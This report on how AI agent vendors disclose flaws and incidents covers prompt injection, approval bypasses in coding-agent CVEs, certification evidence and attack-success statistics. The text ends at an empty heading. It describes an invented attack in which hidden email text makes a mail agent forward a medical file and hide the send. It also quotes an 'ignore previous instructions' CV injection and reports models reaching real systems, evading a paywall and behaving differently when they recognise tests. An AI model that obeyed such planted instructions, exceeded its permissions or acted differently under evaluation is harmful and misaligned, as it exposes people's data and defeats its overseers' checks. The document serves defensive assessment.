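# Security disclosure and incident reporting by vendors of AI agents

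## Agent products and the ways a failure becomes known

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Vendors sell agents that read mail, write code and change records in other systems, and commonly describe them as governed and under control. Security disclosure and incident reporting are how vendors tell others that a product has a fault or has caused harm. Software makers did both long before agents existed, but agents make both harder because several companies usually supply the parts of one product, and each sees only some of what happens when it fails.

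Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or the agent needs a person's input. For example, an agent filing receipts from a business trip reads each photo and enters the amounts in the expense system, whereas a chatbot could only describe the receipts. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit, the agent may ask permission to look up the company's expense policy and then try again.

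### The parts of an agent product and who controls them

A model produces only text, some of which is a request to use a tool, so it cannot send a message or open a file by itself. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding, receives each request, blocks it or carries it out, and adds the result to the model's next input. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, also counts memory, access controls, human approvals and logging among an agent's core components. For the buyer, the organisation that uses the agent and answers for its effects there, the product consists of five parts.

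| Part | What it does in a mail agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the text of messages and instructions into replies and tool requests | The model developer; the vendor, or sometimes the buyer, chooses which model to use |
| Surrounding software | Assembles the model's input, carries out its requests, keeps a log | The product vendor |
| Connected tools | Search a document store, look up a calendar, send mail | Each tool's maker; the buyer decides which to connect |
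| Credentials | Let the agent into a mailbox or a folder | The buyer grants them; the vendor's software uses them |
| Settings | Determine which actions need a person's approval | The vendor chooses the defaults; the buyer can change them |

An agent's model, surrounding software and configuration can come from one company or several. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, using public information and correspondence with their developers. OpenAI makes both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of their configuration to the customer. Staufer and colleagues conclude that with products like Breeze, neither the platform nor the business using it fully controls or sees what the other contributed. Nearly all the products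 in the index depend on one of three model families (GPT, Claude or Gemini), so a weakness in one model can appear in many vendors' products at once.

Because of this division, one can infer little about the product from facts about the model. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) cites a benchmark that keeps the tasks and files constant but varies the harness, the software around the model. The same task can end differently depending on the harness, and Liu evaluates the model and harness together. The agent's credentials matter at least as much. A weakly defended agent with read-only access to a calendar can do little damage, while a single failure by a well-defended agent with access to the finance system can do serious damage.

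### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text, such as a web page or an incoming message, and follows instructions in it as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model treats that line as a command even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

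Prompt injection looks similar to an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately from the command so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way the database attack is.

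Developers label which parts of the sequence came from the user and which from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why by training a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a passage. They used the same training passages under every label, so only the label could make a difference. On real conversations, however, the classifier followed style and identified text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internal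 activity, which outsiders lack for most commercial models, so the explanation is better supported for open models than for closed ones.

Training and filters make injection rarer, but Anthropic, which uses both and also monitors traffic for attacks, writes that its combined safeguards "are not a guarantee". A second line of defence is therefore to limit what a deceived agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every limit in the software around it. David C passes on a simple version of the idea, which is that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A mail agent that followed this rule could not open the company's files while reading a stranger's message. It would also be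 much less useful, which is probably why buyers grant agents more privileges.

A successful prompt injection rarely has a single cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe an injection that makes an agent send private data to a third party. They trace it both to the system, which did too little to clean its input, and to the context, a web page with malicious text. One could add the buyer who granted the access as a third cause. Each cause suggests that a different party should fix the problem, and gives the others a reason to think they don't have to.

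### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for both safety and security. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be implicit, so an agent that mails medical files to strangers has a flaw even if no written policy forbids it. An incident is "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations". Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard", while security specialists use "vulnerability" for threats to software.

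That overlap is awkward where a company handles the two through different channels, so it helps to define a vulnerability more narrowly, as a flaw that someone can exploit to break a security boundary. A security boundary is a limit on what a given person or program may read or do. Suppose a mail agent sometimes attaches the wrong document without outside prompting. This is a flaw and a hazard, but not a vulnerability, because there is nothing for an attacker to exploit. If a stranger can get the agent to attach a document of the stranger's choosing, the flaw is also a vulnerability.

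Neither becomes an incident until something happens, though laws and databases disagree on how much has to happen. If the surrounding software stops the message before it leaves, the flaw remains, but no security violation has occurred by the standard of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which excludes prohibited actions blocked before execution. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions Ezell and colleagues adopt, would also call the episode a "hazard", a term it applies to both events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident.

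Disclosure means telling the public or the product's buyers about a failure. Reporting means telling an authority or an affected party, and it can stay confidential. A vendor may report a failure to an authority without disclosing it, or publish a notice that never reaches the person whose data leaked. "Coordinated disclosure" combines the two, with a researcher reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and allowing time for a repair before the flaw becomes public.

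### An invented case: the mail agent and the medical file

Suppose an engineering firm buys a mail agent that its vendor built on another company's model, and connects it to a document store from a third supplier. An office manager has the agent summarise new mail every morning. One day a message from an unknown sender contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find the newest medical assessment in the personnel folder, forward it to an outside address and leave the forwarding out of the summary.

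The surrounding software copies the whole message, including the hidden words, into the model's input. The model outputs a request to search the document store. The firm gave the agent the office manager's access rights, which cover the personnel folder, so the store returns a file about an employee on sick leave. The model then outputs a request to send the file. The firm had switched off approval for outgoing mail because the constant prompts were a nuisance (Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune such prompts out), so the software sends it. The summary lists the stranger's message as a routine enquiry.

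The buyer, here the engineering firm, is closest to the event but could still miss it, because its records show a permitted account opening a permitted folder and sending an email. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. Someone might spot the message in the sent folder, or a filter on outgoing data might flag it, but the firm could then easily blame the leak on the office manager's carelessness. To trace the leak to the agent, the firm needs a record of what the model read and requested, which not every product supplies. For 12 of their 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit. A firm that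 works out what happened may turn approvals back on without telling anyone.

The maker of the document store also has a log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a tool provider's logs reveal more about the tool's own effects, while the agent deployer's logs reveal more about the agent's overall behaviour. In this case the store's log contains one ordinary retrieval with valid credentials, so the maker has no reason to investigate.

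If the vendor hosts the agent and keeps full records, it has the best evidence of the sequence of events, from the hidden text to the search and the send. But it doesn't know that the file was confidential or that nobody wanted it sent. Because customers buy the product to forward documents, the send looks normal. The vendor will probably learn of the incident through a support request, if the firm makes one. Support staff may advise a change of settings and close the request. If they do not report it further, other customers with the same settings learn nothing. The model developer also learns nothing unless the vendor passes the case on, although a developer that monitors its traffic might detect the injection independently, without knowing whose file it concerned.

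A security researcher can open a trial account, fill it with dummy files and send it a message with hidden text. If the agent sends back one of the files, she has shown that the vulnerability exists, but not whether anyone has used it. She then has to work out whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers did not know which channels existed, that developers often had two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients do not by default pass a report on to other affected companies, so if she writes only to the vendor, the model developer and the vendors of rival products built on the same model may not learn of the vulnerability. The FLARE-AI reporting system is meant to close this gap.

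Her report could still reveal the leak if the vendor searched its old records for the same pattern and found the engineering firm's case. She cannot search those records herself. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers and deployers hold the evidence needed to explain an agent's failure, such as activity logs and system documentation. Whether a known flaw leads to the discovery of an unnoticed incident therefore depends on how long those companies keep their logs and whether they choose to search them.

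The employee on sick leave has the most at stake and the least access to evidence. She has no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of the agent. She finds out about the leak if her employer tells her or if the recipient uses the file. In the latter case, she sees a leaked document but no sign that software sent it, so any complaint she makes will be about her employer.

A regulator cannot see the mailbox, so it depends on one of these parties to come forward. Her complaint would lead the regulator to the engineering firm, and to the vendor only if the firm had identified the cause. If the firm believes its office manager made a mistake, it will report a misdirected email in good faith, and the regulator will count it as one.

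The public might learn of the case from a notice by the vendor, an article by the researcher, the press or a database of AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues observe that such databases are voluntary and draw largely on already public material, so whatever keeps a case from becoming public also tends to keep it out of the databases. A newspaper could report on the leaked medical file in the same month that the researcher publishes her findings, and readers of both would have no way to connect them.

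## What vendors mean by "governed" and "controllable"

Neither word has a fixed technical meaning. A vendor that calls an agent "governed" may mean that software blocks certain actions, that the buyer can turn on such blocking, or only that the company has a written policy. The vendor of the mail agent that leaked a medical file could honestly have called it governed, because the agent came with an approval step, which the engineering firm had switched off. To test the label, a buyer has to break it into specific properties that an observation could show to be false.

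### The properties behind the words

An agent with its own identity acts under an account made for it, with only the permissions its task needs. In May 2025 Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, a service for such accounts. A vendor's claim that an agent has its own identity is false if the agent's actions are logged under an employee's name, or if the agent can open a folder its task does not require. Outside the buyer's systems, identity means that a website can recognise the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products they studied that signed its web requests cryptographically. Seven products publish stable labels and network addresses that a site can check, while six use labels resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant"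 and may therefore ignore a site's instructions to automated crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

The most familiar promise is human approval. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it told users that the product would ask permission before consequential actions. Which actions require approval varies by type of agent. In the index, command-line coding tools ask before editing files or running commands, whereas browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The claim is false if the agent even once takes an action the vendor listed as needing approval without asking, or if it asks to take one action and then takes a different one.

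Some approval promises are too vague for that test. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), Anthropic has emphasised that investment recommendations and client communications in its product for financial advisers remain subject to human review and approval. An adviser cannot tell from this whether the software holds each message until someone approves it or Anthropic simply expects advisers to read what they send. Observing the software could disprove only the first claim, that the software holds messages for approval.

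Logs supply the evidence for most of the other claims. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products provide a detailed trace of the agent's actions and visible reasoning, and that six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. For many business products, it is unclear from public documents whether the buyer can monitor individual runs. A claim of complete logging is false if a connected system records an action that the agent's log lacks. A log can also be accurate but nearly useless, like the engineering firm's record of an ordinary sent email.

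Twenty of the products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n have none, although they run without supervision. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, and a company that relies on its agents will hesitate to do either over one odd email. A vendor's claim that customers can stop an agent is false if the agent takes another action after someone has stopped it. Undoing the agent's work is harder to promise than stopping it. Software can restore an edited file from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a medical file from a stranger's mailbox, so a vendor can promise reversal only for particular kinds of action.

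Resistance to prompt injection is a matter of degree, so a vendor that says its agent resists injection has told the buyer very little unless it also gives a success rate and describes the attacks it tried. If the vendor says its agent prevents injection, one successful attack disproves the claim. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In the same month, Google described a second model in its Chrome browser that reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against injection in seven of the 30 products, and documented vulnerabilities to it in two of the five browser agents.

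Promises about customer data are the hardest for outsiders to disprove. Salesforce advertises that the outside companies supplying models for its agents retain none of its customers' data, and OpenAI says that by default it does not train on business customers' data. Buyers cannot inspect the servers that would hold any copy contradicting these promises, so contradictions tend to surface through an accident, an insider or a court. A vendor can also end up keeping data without acting in bad faith. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright suit by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, and for some months the company held conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect its enterprise customers.

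### Enforced limits, default settings and the released product

Any of these controls can be built into the software around the model or written into the model's instructions, and the difference matters most when something has deceived the model. If the mail server rejects all messages to outside addresses, the agent cannot send one, whatever the model outputs. If the rule is only in the model's instructions, a hidden command in an incoming message may override it. An approval step has the same weakness when the model decides which actions are risky enough to ask about. Google's reviewing model is an intermediate case, because software carries out the veto but a model decides when to use it.

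Enforced limits also fail, usually because someone set them up wrongly. Almazora reports that Anthropic disclosed such a case in the filing for its stock market listing. During cybersecurity testing with an outside partner, an error left a test environment connected to the internet when web access was supposed to be off, and four models reached real computer systems. A setting that shows web access as off is therefore weaker evidence that the limit works than a connection confirmed to be blocked.

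Defaults matter because many customers never change them. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. A buyer who hears only about the default will expect more control than the product provides. Anthropic recommends that investment advisers use its Enterprise plan, which includes audit logs, so an adviser on another plan may not have the same records. Platforms for building agents leave even more to the buyer. Staufer and colleagues found that Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections.

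A vendor may also support a claim about its product with evidence about the model inside it, which the developer may have tested before the product's harness and permissions existed. A vendor's research can also give the impression that its product has been tested. Perplexity has published work on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Security researchers found several injection vulnerabilities in Comet in 2025, including one that let an attacker extract data from services the user had connected.

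### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index comes closest to showing how often vendors publish evidence about the agent itself. Its compilers used language models to search for candidates and found 95. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, pursue broad goals through several steps, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also needed at least one sign of impact: 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry safety groups. It had to be on public sale, usable without engineering skill and suited to general work, which excluded tools that only write code. Thirty products remained at the cutoff of December 31, 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

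Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Seven authors divided the work by field rather than by product, so the same person judged the safety evidence, for example, for all 30 products, and at least one other author reviewed each entry. They marked a field "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

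| Evidence about the agent product | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| System card written for the agent rather than the model alone | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| Outside testing documented | 3 |
| No information found on outside testing | 23 |
| References a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Reports scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

Only four products have their own system cards, in which developers publish their tests, risks and safeguards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the index's case studies counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Only three products have documented outside tests: Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. All of these products come from companies that make their own models. Across the eight safety fields, 66% of entries for business platforms lacked information, compared with 60%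 for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Buyers of business platforms tend to receive compliance certificates instead. HubSpot, for instance, reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze but publishes neither the method nor the results.

Staufer and colleagues see this pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general frameworks but disclose only selected evidence. That is plausible, but the counts are not enough to confirm it or rule it out, because an empty field may mean that nobody ran a test or that the vendor shows its results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The index also describes products as they stood at the end of 2025, and most have changed since. It is weak evidence about safety, but it shows how little a buyer could check publicly before signing a contract. The first index, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper,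 Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems under different criteria and found a published safety policy for 13, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six.

### When the approval step failed

Vendors' claims about user approval are good ones to test against public records, because researchers have repeatedly bypassed approval in coding agents, and vendors have acknowledged this in CVE records, the public entries for known vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-54795, published in August 2025, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Someone who could add text to the agent's input could get it to run a command without the user's confirmation. CVE-2025-55284, published the same month, describes another flaw in Claude Code that allowed it to read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. Anthropic has fixed both.

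Other coding tools had flaws similar to Claude Code's. Under CVE-2025-54136, an attacker could get Cursor to run code that its user had never approved. CVE-2025-53773 concerns GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported the flaw, showed that an attacker could make the agent run commands without asking the user at all. In its short description, Microsoft says that an attacker could run code on the user's machine but does not mention approval, so a buyer who searched the records for failed approvals would have missed this flaw.

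In the affected versions, the claim that the agent asks before running commands was false whenever an attacker exploited the flaw. These records do not show how often that happened, or whether it ever happened outside a researcher's tests. They also do not make Claude Code a worse product than one with no records, since a vendor that invites reports and publishes its repairs will accumulate CVEs, and a product may have none because its vendor does neither. More importantly, the failures were in the software around the model. Moving a limit out of the model's instructions and into code makes it stronger, but the code can have bugs, and an attacker who controls what the agent reads has many chances to find them.

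Approval can also fail without a vulnerability. The engineering firm switched it off, and a tired user may click "yes" forty times a day without reading. In both cases the software works as described, but no one checks the actions that "a person approves." A vendor could improve this by asking for approval only for more serious actions, though it would have to identify those actions correctly.

An agent may also take a step that nobody thought to put on the list. According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had got around a paywall and collected publicly available voter counts for the US state of Georgia without human authorisation. The figures were aggregate totals, so the harm was probably small. If Anthropic had promised any customer that a person authorises each such step, this retrieval alone would have shown the promise to be false.

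### When a control claim is deceptive in US law

A false claim is not always unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

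A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A vendor that advertises strong protection against prompt injection without having tested it may therefore break the law, even if the agent later proves resistant. The law firm FKKS, writing about an earlier FTC demand to OpenAI, noted that the agency had already warned AI companies that the rules on unsubstantiated claims apply to them.

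"Governed" on its own is probably too vague to be deceptive, since a reasonable buyer would not take it as a statement of fact. But a buyer could well rely on a specific claim like "Asks for your approval before every payment." If payments that start from a background trigger skip the approval, disclosing this deep in the technical documents may not be enough to correct the headline claim. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, so a vendor could argue that a security officer at a bank knows to ask about background triggers. That argument would be much weaker if the customer were a dentist with two employees.

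It is harder to judge whether a bug makes a vendor's description deceptive. Reasonable buyers know that software has flaws, so one failed approval prompt that the vendor fixes promptly would probably not make its earlier description deceptive. The vendor faces more legal risk if it learns of the failure and keeps publishing the same unqualified promise. The FTC need not prove intent, but in practice it then matters what the company knew and when, and internal incident records become evidence about the marketing.

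The FTC applied these rules to technical claims in two older cases. In 2020 it alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which would keep even Zoom from reading a meeting's contents, while holding keys that could have let it do so. The dispute was about who could enforce a limit on whom, as a dispute over an agent's permissions would be. In 2025 the agency alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy. That case is relevant to any vendor that tests its product on one kind of material and sells it for use on another. Both companies settled.

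Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a company that bought an agent on a false promise must seek a remedy under its contract or state law. For a first violation, the agency usually obtains an order governing future conduct, and civil fines follow only if the vendor breaks the order. A vendor that promises nothing can still violate Section 5, because a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

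### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking whether it had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or harmed consumers (Fortune, 2023). According to FKKS, the agency asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures of their risks, and descriptions of how it marketed them to business customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter had leaked but said the company would work with the agency.

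The current inquiry is broader. The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start of the inquiry to that summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. That intrusion therefore cannot have been the original reason for the inquiry, although safety incidents have since become a central part of it.

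On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for evidence that can precede a lawsuit but does not allege wrongdoing. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations. According to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company promised with what it knew at the time. The FTC has not said that it is building a case on that comparison.

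Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the same day that Anthropic's public filing for its stock market listing appeared. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. Walker reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI firms of frightening Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A company could therefore see the demands as pressure over its policy views as much as over its products.

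Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also said the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Walker's request for comment in September. In June, however, OpenAI had commented on a separate subpoena from several states over the safety of ChatGPT's users, promising to respond "constructively" and saying it already had protections in place (Fortune, 2026).

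A ruling may come under state law before the FTC issues one. On the same day as the federal demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit concerns a chatbot rather than an agent, but a court deciding it would have to say how specific a safety claim must be before a customer can rely on it. Anthropic's filing also raises the open question of whether the law should treat an AI system as a product or a service. The answer could affect how much the company owes when an autonomous agent causes harm, including under claims that it failed to warn customers.

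## How buyers can test a vendor's claims

Suppose the engineering firm whose mail agent leaked a medical file is choosing a replacement. A vendor says its agent resists prompt injection and never sends mail without approval. Its evidence could be a certificate, a percentage or a report by hired attackers. The best evidence for claims about an agent's behavior comes from someone who attacked the agent under settings like the firm's own and recorded what happened. Much of the evidence vendors provide describes the company rather than the agent's behavior.

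### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence about an agent's behaviour.

| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Does anyone test the agent's behaviour? | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own statement | Nothing | Not necessarily | Method, numbers and version |
| Completed questionnaire | Nothing; the vendor's staff describe their own controls | Not necessarily | Any check of the answers |
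| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its work on AI | No | The product |
| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | Answers about AI controls, plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the second level | No | The product |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's security controls exist and work | Not as a rule | The model, and often its developer |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The company's controls and the results of attacks on the agent | Yes | The buyer's permissions and settings |
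| Vendor's published attack-success rate | The vendor's own attacks | Yes, but often without the product's safeguards | Attacks the vendor did not try |
| Outside red-team report | What hired attackers can make the agent do | Yes | Anything beyond the agreed scope and time |
| Buyer's own trial | The agent with the buyer's tools, permissions and settings | Yes | The vendor's servers, and usually expert attackers |

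A questionnaire gets the vendor's answers in writing and addressed to one buyer, which makes a false answer easier to sue over, but it adds little else. A vendor that has tested its agent with only one hostile email can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test for prompt injection?" The buyer would learn more by asking how many attacks the vendor tried, on which version, and how many worked.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually of three to twelve months. The auditor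 might check that former employees lost their access and that engineers reviewed changes to the code, but doesn't have to test how the agent responds to an email containing malicious instructions. The vendor also decides which systems the audit covers and can leave out suppliers such as the model developer.

The most important part of a SOC 2 report for agents is the list of controls that the auditor assumed customers would operate themselves, but buyers tend to skip it. If that list includes approval of outgoing mail, the auditor's opinion doesn't cover a customer that switched approval off, as the engineering firm did.

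ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor looks for things like assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting mistakes. A company can have all of these and still sell an agent that sends medical files to the wrong people. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, opened its STAR for AI scheme in 2025. At the first level, a vendor publishes its own answers to a questionnaire, so buyers should check the level of a STAR listing before treating it as an outside assessment.

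Unlike the other certificates, AIUC-1 requires testers to attack the agent and to repeat the attacks at least every quarter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. An insurer loses money when it certifies a bad agent, which is a reason to trust the tests, but it also earns money from vendors who want to pass. The certificate applies only to the agent as the vendor set it up for testing, so it no longer applies if a buyer connects the agent to new data, such as a personnel folder.

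Outside red teams, testers hired to act as attackers, vary even more. Some vendors offer as evidence an ordinary penetration test of their website, in which nobody tried to deceive the model. The buyer should ask which version of the agent and which tools the testers had, how long they worked, whether they could revise an attack after it failed, and which findings the vendor left unfixed. If two testers found nothing in three days, that is weak evidence of safety.

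The best evidence depends on the claim. If a vendor promises that its staff cannot read customers' mail, a Type 2 SOC 2 report is better evidence than any trial the buyer could run, because the auditor can see who has access to the servers.

### The arithmetic of attack-success rates

Suppose testers send an agent 300 emails with hidden instructions and the agent follows none of them. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide three by the number of trials. (It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

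The number of trials matters as much as the number of successes. A vendor that tried 20 attacks and saw none succeed can rule out only success rates above about 14%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 trials with no successes. With 300 trials, it could rule out rates above about 1% if no attack succeeded, but only rates above about 1.6% if one did.

Even a 1% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% after 300. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing, and the engineering firm lost the file to a single email.

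Both calculations assume that the attacks in the test resemble the attacks the agent will face, which is rarely true when someone is deliberately attacking it. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a hidden instruction, of which 995 never work on a certain agent and five always do. A tester who picks wordings at random succeeds 0.5% of the time and has a 22% chance of seeing no success in 300 trials. The 1% bound is then correct, but only for an attacker who also picks wordings at random. A real attacker keeps changing the wording until something works and then uses that wording on every customer, with a success rate near 100%.

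In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, tuning their attacks to each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A vendor's security test is more informative if the attacker adapts and the vendor reports the success rate after many attempts as well as after one. Anthropic did both in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, the same attacker never succeeded.

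If those attempts had been independent, a single-attempt rate of 17.8% would have produced a success within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The measured rate was still below 98% after 200 attempts, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and never in others. A buyer therefore cannot work out the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate and needs the vendor to publish both. The coding result also shows why a rate for one use of a model should not reassure someone buying it for another.

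Anthropic has replaced that model several times since. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. A buyer can use this comparison to choose between the two models, but not to learn how often an attack succeeds. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results probably overstate the risk in its own products. They may be closer to the risk in another vendor's product that uses the model without equivalent safeguards. Opus 5.5 also refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison, so a buyer who looked only at prompt injection would miss a weakness to hostile users.

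### Agents that recognise a test

A rate measured in a laboratory also holds outside it only if the agent behaves the same way there. Anthropic's researchers check this by reading a model's internal activity during behavioural audits and scoring whether the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that recognising a test influenced something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

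The post, on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that is more careful when it suspects a test will look safer in the audit than it is, and a buyer cannot correct for that without knowing the size of the effect. However, the 43% figure comes from audits of the model's general conduct and may not apply to prompt injection tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

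### The five-country guidance and the buyer's own trial

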